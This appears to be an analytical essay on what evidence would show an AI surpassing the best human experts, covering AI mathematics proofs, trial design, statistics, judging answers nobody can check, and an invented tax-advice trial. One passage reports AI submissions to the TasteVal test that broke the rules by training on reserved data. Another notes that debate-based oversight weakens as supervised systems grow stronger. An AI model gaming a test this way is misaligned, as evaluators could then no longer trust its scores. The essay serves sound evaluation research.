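A count of solved problems doesn't show how many were attempted. If OpenAI's models produced 706 results from 1,000 attempts, they would be better than any mathematician at finding proofs, but if they made 100,000 attempts, the same results would show that they can search very widely and occasionally succeed. Mathematicians also fail at most of what they try, so a fair comparison needs both sides' success rates on the same list of problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) described one such list in June, with ten previously unseen problems, of which the best AI solved six. The score would probably be higher now, because the test came before the autumn's results.

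When AI had solved only scattered, moderately famous problems, a sceptic could say that those problems happened to suit machines. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. This is a good answer for that one problem, but it doesn't show that AI would do equally well on others. P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, remained unsolved in late November. A list of problems fixed beforehand, such as Epoch AI's, is a better answer to the sceptic, though it covers only problems whose solutions a program can check.

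Mathematicians also build theories and decide which questions are worth asking. Riemann never proved his hypothesis, and his great contribution was to see that the primes depend on the zeros of a function. Tao had said in March that such problems are prized partly because a solution should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Alpöge's account suggests that this solution contains both, but the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in prose, according to Torres. It may take years to find out whether it contains ideas others can use, as the best human proofs do.

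How much of the credit belongs to people is the hardest question to settle. *Quanta* described months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof, whereas most of OpenAI's October results needed little more than a prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore both the greatest achievement and the one with the largest known human contribution. The main evidence for who did what is the statement by Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, although a mathematician has little obvious reason to understate his own part in such a proof. Together, he and Claude exceeded everything mathematicians had managed without AI. To separate their contributions, researchers could give Alpöge's opening idea to Claude without a mathematician and to several leading number theorists without an AI, and see how far each got.

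## What evidence would establish superhuman expertise

A computer-checked proof and a chess rating are strong evidence because neither depends on an expert's opinion. Most professions don't produce results that clear, so showing that an AI exceeds their best members would take a planned study. Official guidance doesn't yet explain how to run one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, leaves out tests of whether AI can do specialised work at a professional level. The standard below therefore combines research on human experts with recent advice on testing AI, and no regulator or company has adopted it.

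### A ladder of claims

A developer who announces that an AI has surpassed human experts could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It beats a named group on a test | Both sides' scores on the same questions, with a description of the people and the conditions |
| It beats typical professionals on sampled tasks | A random sample of tasks from practice and a fair sample of the profession |
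| It beats the best professionals on sampled tasks | Experts with the best measured performance, and enough cases to compare the AI with each of them |
| It beats the best across the domain, in use and over time | All the main kinds of work, including rare and hostile cases, with real clients or patients and a long enough follow-up for mistakes to appear |

Each claim can be true while the next is false, and only the last amounts to superhuman expertise. The first claim concerns a fixed list of questions, and the second concerns the work those questions came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If an AI gets the same 180 of a test's 200 questions right on every run, its accuracy on that test is exactly 90%. But if the 200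 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, its accuracy on the whole set could plausibly be from about 86% to 94%. According to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the American standards agency that published the work, one model can be reliably better than another on the test itself without being reliably better on similar questions.

The fourth claim requires evidence from use over time, because an AI that beats even the best professionals on sampled tasks may still fail when the rules change or when a client leaves out something important.

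### Choosing the cases and the people

The organisers should write down what the domain includes and leaves out before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a developer could run many tests and then define the domain as the parts that went well. The International Network also recommends measuring each skill separately. In law, for example, this would stop fluent writing from hiding weak reasoning.

The organisers should then draw cases at random from practitioners' records, to keep the mix realistic, and add extra rare ones. They should score routine and rare cases separately. Suppose 5% of a field's cases are rare. An AI that handles 98% of routine cases and 60% of rare ones succeeds in 96.1% of all cases (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%). Experts who handle 95% of routine cases and 90% of rare ones succeed in 94.8%. The AI has the better average, but someone with a rare problem would do better with the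 experts.

Experts should qualify for the study by doing well on a separate set of cases, because credentials and reputation are poor guides to performance. The qualifying scores shouldn't count in the comparison, because they partly reflect luck.

Published human baselines often fall well short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that studies commonly used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, and reported no estimates of uncertainty.

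Newer work shows how much the missing details can matter. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, another 28 gave a score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. The researchers then tested people on 960 such questions under different conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question answered 67% correctly. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked answered 81% correctly. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second.

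Benchmark makers are unlikely to limit people to an 80-millisecond glimpse, so time limits probably distort most published baselines less than this. But ordinary test conditions can also distort them. On a test of finding small details in large pictures, people in this study scored at most 61%, while the test's makers had reported 99%. Much of the gap is likely because people in the new study couldn't zoom in, though the two studies also used different answer formats and samples of questions. Kang and colleagues recommend allowing zoom on such tests, or stating that the display limited the human score.

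*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, covers most of what a reader needs to know about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. A claim about the best experts should also include their qualifying scores.

### Tools, scoring and repeated cases

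The AI and the experts should each have the tools they normally use, because a claim about professional work concerns how well the work gets done. Burnell and colleagues instead recommend identical conditions. Many professionals now use AI, so a second group of experts should work without it to show how much of the first group's performance comes from AI. The organisers should also report time and cost, since an expert who loses after an hour might have won with a day.

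Outcomes should decide the scores wherever possible. Where people have to judge the work, they shouldn't know who did it, and an editor should first put the AI's and the experts' work into a common format. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat detail and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. A common format can't remove this habit, but it reduces the advantage of a longer or better-looking answer.

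Someone also has to check that the AI earned its score without breaking the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for violations in every submission to TasteVal, their test of skill at choosing machine-learning experiments, and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation was training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no violations in the leading models' final submissions.

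The AI should attempt each case several times, because a single success may be luck. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that succeed, and averages this across tasks to get its overall consistency. An agent that always succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 30 has a consistency of 1. One that succeeds in 70% of its attempts at every task has a consistency of 0.16 (0.4²). The two are equally accurate, but an employer could give the first agent just the 70 kinds of work it can do.

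Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved little over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. Newer models may do better. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same group notes that agents often cope with a failed tool but can stumble when someone rewords the request. Evaluators should therefore reword some of the cases they repeat. They should also repeat some cases for the experts, disguised so that the experts don't recognize them.

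Rare cases, new cases and deliberate attacks test abilities that routine work doesn't. A new case, such as one under a law passed after the AI was trained, shows whether it can manage without examples to imitate. Attacks matter wherever someone gains from the AI's mistakes. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to players who had studied their weaknesses.

The organisers should publish their analysis plan before the study begins. If they record five unrelated measures and choose one afterwards, an AI that is no better than the experts has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing the usual 5% significance test on at least one of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends fixing the rules for stopping a study early, since a developer could otherwise stop as soon as the AI happened to be ahead.

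### How many cases are enough

If an AI has a probability *p* of winning each of 20 independent comparisons, it wins all 20 with probability *p*²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.86. Twenty wins in a row therefore support a true win rate above about 86%, with 95% confidence (one-sided). With 18 wins and two losses, this lower limit falls to about 72%.

Similar reasoning applies to serious failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a series of operations without complications doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*nf*). That chance is 5% when *nf* is about 3, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*. An AI with no serious failures in 300 cases could still fail about 1% of the time. Ruling out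 a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free cases, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Showing that the AI fails less often than the experts takes even more cases. If the experts fail seriously in 2% of cases and the AI in 1%, a study needs about 1,800 cases each for the AI and the experts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 220 tasks that professionals graded for GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of finished work, would be far too few.

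These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases came from 30 firms, ten from each, cases from the same firm would probably resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.2 between cases from the same firm, the 300 cases would be worth only about 107 independent ones (300/(1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the highest plausible failure rate would rise from 1% to about 2.8%.

### When nobody can check the answer

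Scoring becomes much harder once an AI is better than the people who judge it or write the answer key. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives the example of an AI that detects cancers on scans where no doctor can see them. Its score would fall, because the key would count each of these detections as a false alarm.

One remedy is to look for contradictions. Rotating or reflecting a chess position doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible, so a program should rate both versions the same. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested this with 200,000 such positions on Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human. In about 180 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). At least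 one rating must have been badly wrong each time, and a tester could see this without being good at chess.

Passing these tests proves little, as with the consistency index for human judges. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass them all. Leela beats every human even though it fails some of them.

Waiting can settle some questions. If doctors follow the patients whose scans the AI flagged, they will learn within a few years which ones had cancer. But waiting doesn't help when doctors reject the AI's advice, because a treatment that no one prescribes produces no results. A randomised trial could test the treatment, though an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to approve one if every specialist considers the treatment harmful.

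Some answers are easier to check than to find. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody fully understands, and mathematicians can often confirm a specific mistake in an argument too long for them to check in full. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on confirming specific mistakes. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and looked for errors in the answers. An answer was accepted unless a model identified a specific error in it and other models, acting as judges, upheld the claim. People with advanced degrees decided the cases on which the judges disagreed. The test ranked the models similarly to ordinary mathematics contests.

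An answer can survive this process and still be wrong. In 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, a checking model found that the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Contradictions were much rarer between answers from the strongest models, but strong models can agree on a wrong answer. The method also needs a field where mistakes are specific and checkable, so it suits engineering calculations better than diplomatic strategy.

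AI can also help judges. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with non-experts on little-known scientific topics, about half of whom started with a mistaken view. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so even after a debate these judges were much too unreliable to rank leading experts. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study in which debate and three other methods of supervision all became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

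An AI judge that replaces a human one is limited by its own mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges pass wrong answers they would have given themselves, and mark down right answers to questions they would have got wrong. If a judge that gets 80% of the questions right marks a perfect system against its own answers, it will give that system 80%. Adding more AI judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) therefore compared its four AI judges with doctors who couldn't see the AI verdicts. For AI news reporting, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) instead adjusts AI judges until they match experts' consensus. Such judges can recognise expert-level work, but they will tend to mark down answers better than the consensus.

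Organisers can test judges, with or without help, by planting errors in the work they review. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends counting false alarms too, since a judge who rejects everything catches every error. In its example, an automated checker raises a judge's *d*′, a measure of how well the judge separates sound work from faulty work, from 1.645 to 2.993. A judge who wrongly rejects 5% of sound work would then catch about 91% of errors, up from 50%. This method is limited because people can plant only the kinds of error they already understand.

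In a field where none of these methods works, an AI might be superhuman, but nobody could establish the fourth claim on the ladder.

### An imagined trial of tax advice

Suppose a company says that its AI gives better tax advice than any human adviser in one country. All the figures in this example are invented. The test's organisers define the domain as advice to individuals and small firms, which leaves out multinational companies and court cases. They draw 300 ordinary cases at random from the records of many firms. They add 100 that are rare or involve new laws, and 60 in which the client is hiding something.

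Two hundred advisers each work through 30 older cases, and the best 12 go on to the main trial. Each new case goes to the AI and to one of the 12. Actors play the clients using real files, so the AI and the adviser both have to ask for the facts. The advisers can use their usual software and consult colleagues. Some cases return later with different names and figures, to test consistency.

Where the law gives a definite answer, a program calculates what each client would pay over five years, including penalties and fees. Former tax inspectors judge the other cases without knowing who gave the advice. The published plan defines a serious error as one that costs the client more than a tenth of a year's income.

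| Cases | AI better | Adviser better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| 100 rare or new | 46 | 44 | 10 |
| 60 with a deceptive client | 14 | 38 | 8 |

The AI wins 67% of the ordinary cases that have a winner (95% confidence interval 61% to 72%). It leads 11 of the 12 advisers but trails the twelfth 10 to 13, a gap that could easily be luck. As the plan provides for such a result, the twelfth adviser takes on another 150 ordinary cases. The AI wins 84 of the 140 that have a winner, or 60% (52% to 68%). It has now beaten the best advisers on ordinary cases, which is the third claim on the ladder.

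It hasn't established the fourth. The AI and the advisers do equally well on rare and new cases, and the advisers are clearly better with deceptive clients, whom any tax adviser will meet. On ordinary cases, the AI makes three serious errors and the advisers make six, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. The AI's true rate of serious errors could be as high as 2.6%.

The company could truthfully say that its AI beats leading advisers on ordinary personal and small-business cases. If the company then fixes the AI's weakness with deceptive clients, the organisers need new cases from people who have studied the repaired system. If the AI passes those and also beats the advisers on rare cases, the next step is to randomly assign willing clients to the AI or a leading adviser and follow them through several years of audits. Distinguishing a serious error rate of 1% from one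 of 2% would take about 1,800 clients in each group.

### Three objections

Hardly any human expert could meet this standard. A leading tax adviser is rarely the best in every part of the field, and nobody has tested most advisers on a random sample of cases. But the standard is for the claim that an AI exceeds every expert, and a person who claimed to be the best in the world would need similar evidence. Chess programs show that most of this evidence can be obtained for a machine. The standard would be too strict as a licence to practise. Professionals work after passing much weaker tests, and a clinic or tax office could sensibly use an AI that satisfies only the second claim if it is cheaper or no one else is available.

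Another objection is that such studies cost too much and finish too late. TasteVal comes close to the standard in several ways. Its human attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, so one attempt by each of its 24 experts would cost about $219,000. But the organisers can reuse the human results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the same experts, and all 42 runs of the best model together cost only about $12,000. The organisers would have to keep the cases secret and retest the experts periodically, since people's tools improve too.

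The delay is harder to avoid. On TasteVal, the leading models' computing advantage doubled about every three months from December 2025, so few people would still be using the tested model by the end of a three-year follow-up. The organisers could rerun the earlier stages on each new version and treat the follow-up as evidence about the service as a whole. Even so, people will often have to decide whether to use an AI before anyone has tested the fourth claim, and they should then rely on the strongest claim that the evidence supports.

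Dangerous abilities need a different rule. If a company's model beats a good group of experts on a hacking test, the company should act on that result immediately, because the harm could come long before anyone proves the fourth claim.

The last objection is that expertise requires membership of a community, which no test can capture. It draws on Harry Collins's account of the knowledge that people acquire by living and working together. Tax advice provides some support for it, because the right answer sometimes depends on what inspectors will accept, and advisers learn this partly by talking to them. But if that knowledge matters, clients of an AI that lacks it should face more penalties or overpay tax, and a long enough trial would detect this.

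The parts of a job that depend on being accepted by other people are harder to test. A senior adviser may persuade the tax authority to change a bad rule because officials have trusted the adviser for 20 years. An AI might have better arguments and still fail if officials won't meet with it. Evaluators could count this as a failure to do the job, but the trial couldn't show how well the AI would do if officials treated it as a colleague.
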